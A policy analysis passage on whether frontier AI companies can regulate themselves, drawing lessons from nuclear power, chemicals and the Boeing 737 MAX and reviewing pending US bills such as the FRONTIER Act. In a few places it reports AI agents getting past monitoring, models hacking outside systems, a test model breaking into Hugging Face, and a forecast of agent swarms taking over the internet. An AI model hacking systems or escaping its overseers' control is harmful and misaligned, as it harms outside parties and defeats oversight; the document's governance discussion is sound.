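The operators had good reason to care about one another's safety. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they recognised that any one company's actions affected them all. They also had money at stake, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a major accident beyond what the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and scorns the federal regulator, says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

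INPO has no legal authority over the operators, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that the industry had not meant INPO to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses and inspects reactors and can fine their owners. King and Lenox quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that by 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

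Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account of INPO's success, and the industry's output is consistent with it. US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. Plants with safety problems often have to shut down, so the rise suggests that operators were running their plants better. It is weaker evidence that INPO caused the improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but they can't do so for nuclear power because every operator joined INPO.

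INPO also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's lid to a thin steel lining, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists has opposed letting plants' self-assessments replace the NRC's engineering inspections, which look specifically for hidden flaws.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

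### Aviation: employees who work for the regulator

Aircraft makers have less freedom than AI companies because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards and must certify each new design. But the law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The company still pays these authorized representatives while they judge its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because they know the aircraft well and it doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself. Its own engineers are supposed to check the riskiest and most novel features.

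The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, examines how this system failed. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32%). By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Each time, false readings from a sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

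In a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013, another Boeing team decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan. Later, a representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Boeing did not properly address the concern, and the representative did not take it to the FAA.

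Not all of this broke FAA rules, since the representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure" from their employer. Boeing was trying to keep up with a new Airbus model, and managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The FAA did not reliably check this pressure, because its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

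US airlines had an excellent safety record for years while delegation was in place, with only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee thinks this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The FAA still had the power to ground the aircraft and used it three days after the second crash. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the agency more control over the employees who work on its behalf.

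### Which conditions hold for AI

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, says that in effective programmes someone outside the industry can put pressure on members, compliance checks are clear and impartial, and members can revise the rules. Experience in the three industries suggests that self-regulation also works better when results are measurable and one company's failure hurts the others.

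| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A regulator behind the private checks** | Regulators existed but did not enforce the programme | Yes, the NRC | Yes, but the FAA delegated too much | No federal safety regulator; California enforces companies' own frameworks |
| **Measurable results** | Yes, published emissions | Yes, including plant output and shutdowns | Yes for accidents, but too late to prevent the crashes | Partly; no reliable measure of catastrophic risk |
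| **Shared cost of one firm's failure** | Mainly reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Mostly Boeing's own cost | Mainly reputation and the threat of new laws |
| **Power to punish** | Expulsion, never used | Referral to the NRC; higher insurance costs | The FAA can fine a company or ground its aircraft | Limited state fines; none under the accord |

The most obvious condition missing in frontier AI is a regulator, since neither the Commerce Department's AI institute nor export law was designed to enforce companies' safety frameworks. INPO could refer a dangerous nuclear plant to a regulator with known powers over safety, but no federal agency has a clear duty to act if an auditor finds a dangerous AI model.

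King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme because a federal law required plants to publish their emissions, whether or not they belonged to it. AI companies could publish similar data, such as how often their agents get past monitoring per million tasks, but the incident reports they file in California are confidential.

One AI company's failure can hurt the others, since a serious accident could bring stricter laws for all. But this also tempts each company to leave the work of preventing accidents to the others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free-riding problem and the risk that poor performers will join a programme to improve their image. The nuclear industry had an advantage here because government regulation limited competition between operators, so a power company that shut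 a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. An AI company that delays a model may lose many customers within weeks.

The AI industry also has no private body that can punish a company effectively, and antitrust law may limit how far competitors can penalise one another. The companies can monitor one another fairly easily, though, because only six signed the accord, compared with INPO's 27 members and about 180 in the chemical association.

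The 737 MAX also points to a problem with the internal safety teams that companies promised under the accord. Like Boeing's representatives, team members will check their own employer's work, but they will report to a committee of the company's board instead of a regulator. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem if they are free to publish their findings.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

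Comparisons with other industries may mislead because AI risks are harder to measure and change faster. An inspector from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can compare a reactor with dozens of others, many of which use designs that have changed little in decades. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and researchers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the likelihood of one. AI companies' own rules are also unstable, as Anthropic's frequent revisions of its scaling policy show.

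This is a strong objection to expecting an AI version of INPO to work as well, because INPO's inspectors know much more about what a well-run reactor looks like than AI evaluators know about what makes a model safe. But it does little to weaken the lesson from the chemical industry. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can become a "smoke screen" for poor performers when outsiders cannot judge how well each company is doing, and poor measurement makes this more likely in AI.

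Regulators might also struggle to keep detailed rules up to date when technology changes rapidly. A private body might revise its standards faster, but it would still need someone to enforce them. Careful checks can also miss problems introduced by updates, as happened with the 737 MAX. Boeing had it certified as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which encouraged engineers to treat MCAS as a small addition and pay too little attention to its effects on the rest of the aircraft. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing only the parts of a system it has changed.

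A more worrying difference is that the first serious AI failure could do more damage. The chemical, nuclear and aviation industries all made major changes after an accident exposed the problem. AI companies' frameworks cover harms that could kill thousands of people or more, so waiting for an accident before making changes would be reckless. Companies and officials can learn earlier from the smaller agent incidents of 2026, but only if developers report them in enough detail for others to understand what went wrong.

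## The arguments for and against relying on private frameworks

President Trump wants AI companies to manage the risks of their own models. After six of them signed the White House accord in September 2026, he told reporters that they "understand that they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. His adviser David Sacks praised them for taking responsibility. Two of the signatories think self-policing is not enough. OpenAI's June policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

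The dispute over private frameworks is about whether someone outside the company should be able to overrule its decisions, and who that should be. Hardly anyone wants companies to give up their frameworks.

### What a company gains from a safeguard

A safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. Suppose it costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would cause harm H, and the company would bear a share s of that harm through compensation, lost customers and damage to its own business. A company that cares only about profit adopts the safeguard if:

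s × Δp × H > c

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the probability of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and the company would bear 10% of the harm. (These numbers are invented.) The safeguard reduces society's expected harm by 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million, well above its cost. But the company's share of that reduction is only $5 million, so it declines the safeguard to avoid a net loss of $15 million.

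Liability, fines and reputation could each change the decision:

| Change | Company's expected benefit from the safeguard | Adopts it for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| Liability raises the company's share of the harm to 25% | $12.5 million | No |
| Liability raises its share to 50% | $25 million | Yes |
| $3 million fine for skipping the safeguard, with a 50% chance of detection | $6.5 million | No |
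| $40 million fine, with a 50% chance of detection | $25 million | Yes |
| Better reputation brings $16 million in extra profit | $21 million | Yes |

Liability works here only if the company expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm. That is hard to achieve when victims struggle to prove what caused their losses. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so one with $5 billion in assets can cover at most 10% of a $50 billion disaster, however strict the law is. The largest developers could pay much more. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. For a company of that size, problems of proof probably weaken liability more than the risk of bankruptcy does, except in the worst disasters.

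A fine can apply before anyone gets hurt, but it has to be large. With a 50% chance of detection, it would have to exceed $30 million to change the company's decision. That is ten times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

Amodei makes the best argument for relying on reputation. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and says he sometimes sees a similar one with customers and the media. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the reward could plausibly be $15 million in extra profit or easier recruitment.

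However, the evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and companies can improve their reputation only through what outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a published risk report but usually cannot tell whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Customers and recruits did not know about those warnings at the time, so they could not react to them.

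The model also leaves out conscience. Managers may care about people they would never have to compensate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up sales in 2026 by holding back AI models. But a policy that depends on this concern works only as long as the people in charge share it.

### When a rival might not wait

Competition can stop a company from adopting a safeguard that would otherwise save it money. Suppose stricter liability has raised the company's share of the harm to 50%. The safeguard now costs the company $20 million and saves it $25 million, a net gain of $5 million. But it also delays the launch of a new model, and a rival that does not wait would take $40 million of profit from the company. The rival faces the same choice.

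| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts it** | Both gain $5 million | Company loses $35 million; rival gains $40 million |
| **Company skips it** | Company gains $40 million; rival loses $35 million | Neither gains or loses |

Each company earns more by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does, so both skip it, even though each would be $5 million better off if both adopted it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in September, described something similar when he wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

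If the law required a safeguard, neither of two competing companies could gain an advantage by skipping it. This gives companies a good reason to sincerely ask for regulation. A private agreement could have the same effect, and Amodei has suggested that the government issue antitrust waivers so that companies can make one.

An agreement would not help in the original example, where each company bears only 10% of the harm. If both adopted the safeguard, each would lose $15 million, so neither would have a financial reason to sign. Agreements can end a race that all the companies would like to leave, but they don't make companies pay for harm to other people.

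Anthropic's own plans suggest that competition affects how cautious a company is willing to be. Amodei wants a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future models. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It may want to test the idea before extending it, but a longer wait would also put it at a greater disadvantage if its rivals did not wait too. Despite the competition, Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment.

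### Whether officials can keep up

In the model so far, everyone knows how much the safeguard helps. If it actually lowers the probability of disaster by only 0.02 percentage points, it costs $20 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a law requiring it would waste money. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk that precisely.

The most serious argument for leaving the details to companies is that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei connects this argument with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. Amodei writes that when Anthropic fixed a list of requirements in advance for its own framework, the ones that mattered very little could take up 95% of the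 work, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much more easily than Congress can amend a law.

For these reasons, Anthropic at first supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices but did not prescribe them. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft.

Some critics doubt that the evidence has improved so much. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (Il Foglio, 2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast from the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test with safeguards turned off. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (The Blaze, 2026) recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research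 director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which now looks primitive, for fear of fake news and spam.

The objection to Amodei's forecast is fair, since he presents the forecast as a worry and not as the result of a calculation. The comparison with GPT-2 is less persuasive, because the danger was hypothetical in 2019, whereas agents broke into real systems in 2026.

Lawmakers can also regulate without writing a list of tests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that they start with broad duties, have regulators closely monitor how companies meet them, and add detailed rules as knowledge improves. This would avoid much of the waste that Amodei describes, but it requires officials who know enough to challenge a company's explanation. Without such officials, a broad duty would leave companies with nearly as much freedom as they have now.

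The need for expertise is partly a reason to start early. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities can spread quickly to other developers. They regard self-regulation as an important first step, but they also want companies to register and report to the government so that officials can learn about the models before they have to make urgent decisions.

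OpenAI proposes mandatory government tests of the most capable models before release, but only once the Commerce Department's AI institute has enough staff and expertise. If the institute then missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency. But an administration that wanted weak oversight could underfund the institute and let the deadlines pass.

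### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets" to combine the government's authority with the speed of private firms. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goals. The regulators could pay engineers more than a federal agency does and change a test within weeks. Amodei's June essay includes a similar system as one option for testing models.

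Companies might hire whichever private regulator was easiest to please, as they might with auditors. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licences of lax ones. But officials might struggle to spot a lax regulator, because its clients could avoid accidents for years by luck.

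Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify its safety practices. In return, the law would protect the developer from liability when customers misused its models.

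This exchange can lead a company to adopt a safeguard that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the $50 billion disaster in the earlier example would result from customer misuse and has a probability of 0.5%. A company that bears 10% of the harm expects to pay 0.10 × 0.005 × $50 billion = $25 million. If certification requires the $20 million safeguard and removes all of this liability, the company saves $5 million by joining.

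Once a company is certified, it has no financial reason to do more than the certificate requires. The safeguard has lowered the probability of harm only to 0.4%, and anyone harmed could no longer sue the developer. A weak certificate would be worse than none, because it would remove the threat of lawsuits while requiring little of the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic might benefit from such protection, but neither has asked for all of it. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which are general exemptions from responsibility for severe harm. According to InfoCom, Amodei's November proposal would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new safety rules.

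### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies also have more staff to help write the standards. The commentator in The Blaze makes both points against Amodei's plan.

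Il Foglio's commentator goes further and calls the plan a kind of cartel. Anthropic lets outside evaluators work in its offices and then asks governments to require the same of its competitors. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". The commentator also sees Anthropic as both parties in Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which comes from the observation that preachers and illegal alcohol sellers both gained from bans on legal sales.

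Trump made nearly the opposite objection in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and secure their dominance. Their effect depends largely on details such as whether a rule sets one fixed fee for everyone or applies only above a certain level of revenue.

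The suspicion about motives is still reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down together, the leader has a better chance of staying ahead. But a leader caught in the prisoner's dilemma would ask for the same rule, so the motive can't be inferred from the request. Lawmakers can judge the rule by its likely effect on risk and the burden it would place on newcomers.

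OpenAI recommends limiting compulsory tests to the most capable models so that the law does not protect "today's industry structure". The revenue thresholds in state laws have a similar effect. Such limits help new companies, but they can also exempt small developers that build dangerous models, which becomes easier as training gets cheaper.

Self-regulation can protect large companies too. The accord's six signatories will set standards together, and developers outside the group are not promised a role. An antitrust waiver would make it harder for an excluded competitor to challenge those standards in court. If market power is the main concern, standards from a public body that must consult newcomers look safer than standards from the market leaders.

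### Competition with China

The administration's main argument against strict rules is that they would slow American companies and let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump has said, according to Business Standard. Amodei shares much of this concern and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Delays could reduce the American lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Commerce Department's institute estimated in May at eight months. By a rough calculation, an American company that finishes two major models a year and waits 60 days before using each one for AI research would lose up to four months a year. At that rate, the lead would disappear in two years if Chinese developers kept their pace. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

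Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation. He thinks a longer American lead would give companies time to be careful. OpenAI also supports stronger export controls. Some safety rules would directly help protect that lead, since a company with poor security may have its model stolen by a foreign thief however fast it works.

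The administration could reply that such controls may leak, and that Chinese developers have narrowed gaps before. Cooperation with China is also uncertain. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to Amodei, however, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

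The argument about China supports avoiding delay more strongly than it supports letting companies regulate themselves. A company that kept a strict promise to pause would lose as much time as one that paused because a law required it. Private frameworks save time only if companies choose safeguards that are more efficient than those officials would choose, or weaker. The administration's case is reasonable if the safeguards are more efficient. If they are weaker, the United States would be accepting more danger to stay ahead, and someone would have to decide how much danger to accept.

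### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

At present, developers largely decide for themselves how much risk to impose on everyone else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares their work on superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette", according to AP. AP also reports that Amodei said last year there was a one in four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly". In November he argued that the danger depends on how developers and governments act, so it is not a fixed probability. That is a good reason to try to reduce the risk, but it doesn't explain why a company should decide how much of it other people have to live with.

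Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to Amodei or any other executive, whether or not they are sincere. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

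Supporters of self-regulation can answer that the current approach is democratic too, because voters elected Trump and he chose to rely on the companies. A poll finding that people think AI is moving too fast does not show which law they want. This answer supports the president's right to choose the policy, but does not settle whether he chose wisely. A later Congress or president could also take the decision away from the companies with an equally good mandate.

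A better argument for private control is that governments can abuse their power. Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026 make this a practical concern. An administration with the power to license models could use it to punish a company it disliked or to demand that a company remove a safeguard. The Blaze's commentator also fears that foreign governments could use international rules to restrict what AI systems may say in the United States.

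Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given sole control of AI. Under his June proposal, the government could block a model only because of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens those dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would not stop every abuse, but they would give a company grounds to challenge one. The public currently has no comparable way to challenge a company's decision to release a model.

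### Where the middle positions agree

Between pure self-policing and a ban on superintelligence, the main proposals resemble one another more than the public argument suggests.

| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Does the developer have to take part? | What happens if it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Private bodies authorised by the government | No | No certificate, and so no protection from liability |
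| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators licensed by the government | Yes, but it chooses the regulator | The regulator can act; the government can remove a lax regulator's licence |
| OpenAI | The Commerce Department's institute, certified private assessors and annual auditors | Yes | Penalties for breaking safety, reporting or transparency duties, but no power to block a release |
| Amodei | A government agency or licensed private testers | Yes | The government can block a release, and under the November version also training or internal use |
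| Anderljung and colleagues | Outside experts and a public authority | Yes | The authority enforces standards, possibly through licences |

All five give the government a part in deciding who is qualified to check a developer, unlike the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. None relies on Congress to write the technical tests, and all allow for private expertise. OpenAI would also keep companies' own frameworks and have auditors check whether the companies follow them.

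Many of those involved also think voluntary action is useful while Congress debates. Amodei argues that companies should work together on standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Companies can try this arrangement now, and a later law could require it.

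OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, which would spare companies from conflicting requirements. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. That would protect the public better if Congress passed a weak law, but companies might have to follow several sets of rules.

They also disagree about who makes the final decision on a release. Under OpenAI's plan, the institute could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The public would therefore know if a company ignored a serious warning, and the company could lose customers and face a stronger lawsuit later. But it could still release the model, even if other people would bear most of the harm, whereas Amodei would let the government block the release.

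## The federal bills before Congress

Several bills in Congress would let the government block a release in some circumstances, but none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the newly elected members take their seats on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Three tiers of developer under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill comes from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, for comment. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

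The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
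| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The spending test matters because a company can build a dangerous model before it has much revenue. A company that earned $30 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over the period would count as large under this bill but fall far below California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), argues that the tiers let smaller companies avoid unnecessary federal red tape.

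A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

Under the bill, as in California, a large developer would choose its own risk thresholds, publish its framework and have to follow it. The main addition is a set of minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary would set within 180 days. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these minimums as binding on developers. However, the section of the bill that requires a framework and sets the penalty for not having one doesn't mention them. Congress could easily fix this, but as written, the bill could lead to a lawsuit over whether a company can be fined for a framework that doesn't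 meet the minimums.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example of a $20 million safeguard, a fine had to exceed $30 million to change the company's decision. A 31-day breach could lead to a fine that large.

The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it counts "loss of control" of a model as such an incident even if no one dies or is injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, although the bill does not define loss of control. The bill has no specific rule on how to contain a model during testing. After the break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add one and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

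### Licensed verification organizations

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. This arrangement resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose. To get a licence, an applicant would have to describe its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, says that competing organizations could keep improving their methods, whereas a statute would lock in a single test.

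The yearly audit asks only whether a company follows its framework. The verification organization would also judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models that only employees use. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the model passes when:

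B > p × L

A company could pass this test without adopting safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is $50 billion, less than its benefits, so it passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion, but the company could pass the test without it. The Hand formula used in negligence cases would favour the safeguard.

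The organization would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. The company would also have to publish a summary and a redacted report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the organization would have to report this within seven days, which would help with the problem of audits going out of date.

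The bill sets no penalty for a company that rejects a recommendation. The Under Secretary would have to define by rule when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the system's strength depends on these unwritten rules.

The developer would choose its verification organization and would be tempted to hire a lenient one. To discourage leniency, an organization would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed the standard, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organization only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protects a small non-profit from ruin, but makes the threat of losing its licence the main pressure on it to be strict. Developers would get no such immunity, although they would under Dean Ball's proposal.

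The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire an organization would begin up to a year after the first organization with spare capacity got its licence.

### The power to stop a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organization that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

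The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

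Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Under the bill, Lutnick would have had to state the conditions for lifting his order and show Anthropic the evidence behind it. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end under the bill without a court reviewing it.

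The bill would also ban federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This ban might not have stopped the June order, since Lutnick based it on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could cite the same danger to use export controls again.

The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official, but would not need their agreement. The power to stop a model would therefore remain with a member of the president's cabinet. The bill does not mention the Commerce Department's AI institute. The June draft would have put the institute in charge and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year,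 the amount Obernolte has said the institute will eventually need.

A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would write the institute into law and fund it at $20 million a year. This would double its regular budget and make it harder for a president to abolish, but companies' frameworks would remain voluntary under federal law.

### Other ways to give the government control

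Some members of Congress want more direct government control than the FRONTIER Act provides. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

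Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but their bill would probably not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI was testing a model it had not released. A rule covering such incidents would have to apply to models inside the company, as the FRONTIER Act does.

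The American AI Security Act, from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make something like the June executive order's testing scheme compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would get 30 days to review a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

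Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the testing to the Department of Energy instead. Hawley says in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that Congress needs some way to track AI's national security risks.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
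|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Developers of powerful models, as defined in Commerce rules | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| **Who writes the standard** | Each company, above a minimum set by Commerce | Homeland Security | Commerce, with defence and intelligence officials | Energy Department |
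| **Who checks** | Auditors and licensed verification organizations | Homeland Security receives incident reports within 15 days | NSA | Energy Department |
| **Who can stop a model** | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Homeland Security, after a serious incident | NSA, in effect, by setting conditions for release | Energy Department can hold up a release if the developer won't take part in testing |
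| **What a company risks** | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | A delayed or blocked release | At least $1 million a day |
| **Role of the company's own safety work** | Its framework becomes compulsory | It builds its own means of shutdown | It gives the NSA its test results and release plans | It supplies information for the government's tests |

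The FRONTIER Act relies most on companies' own frameworks and would let the government intervene in a release only in an emergency. A model could fail its assessment by a verification organization and still go on sale if the danger was serious but not imminent. The American AI Security Act would let the government act earlier, but it depends on whether the NSA can test a model properly in 30 to 60 days.

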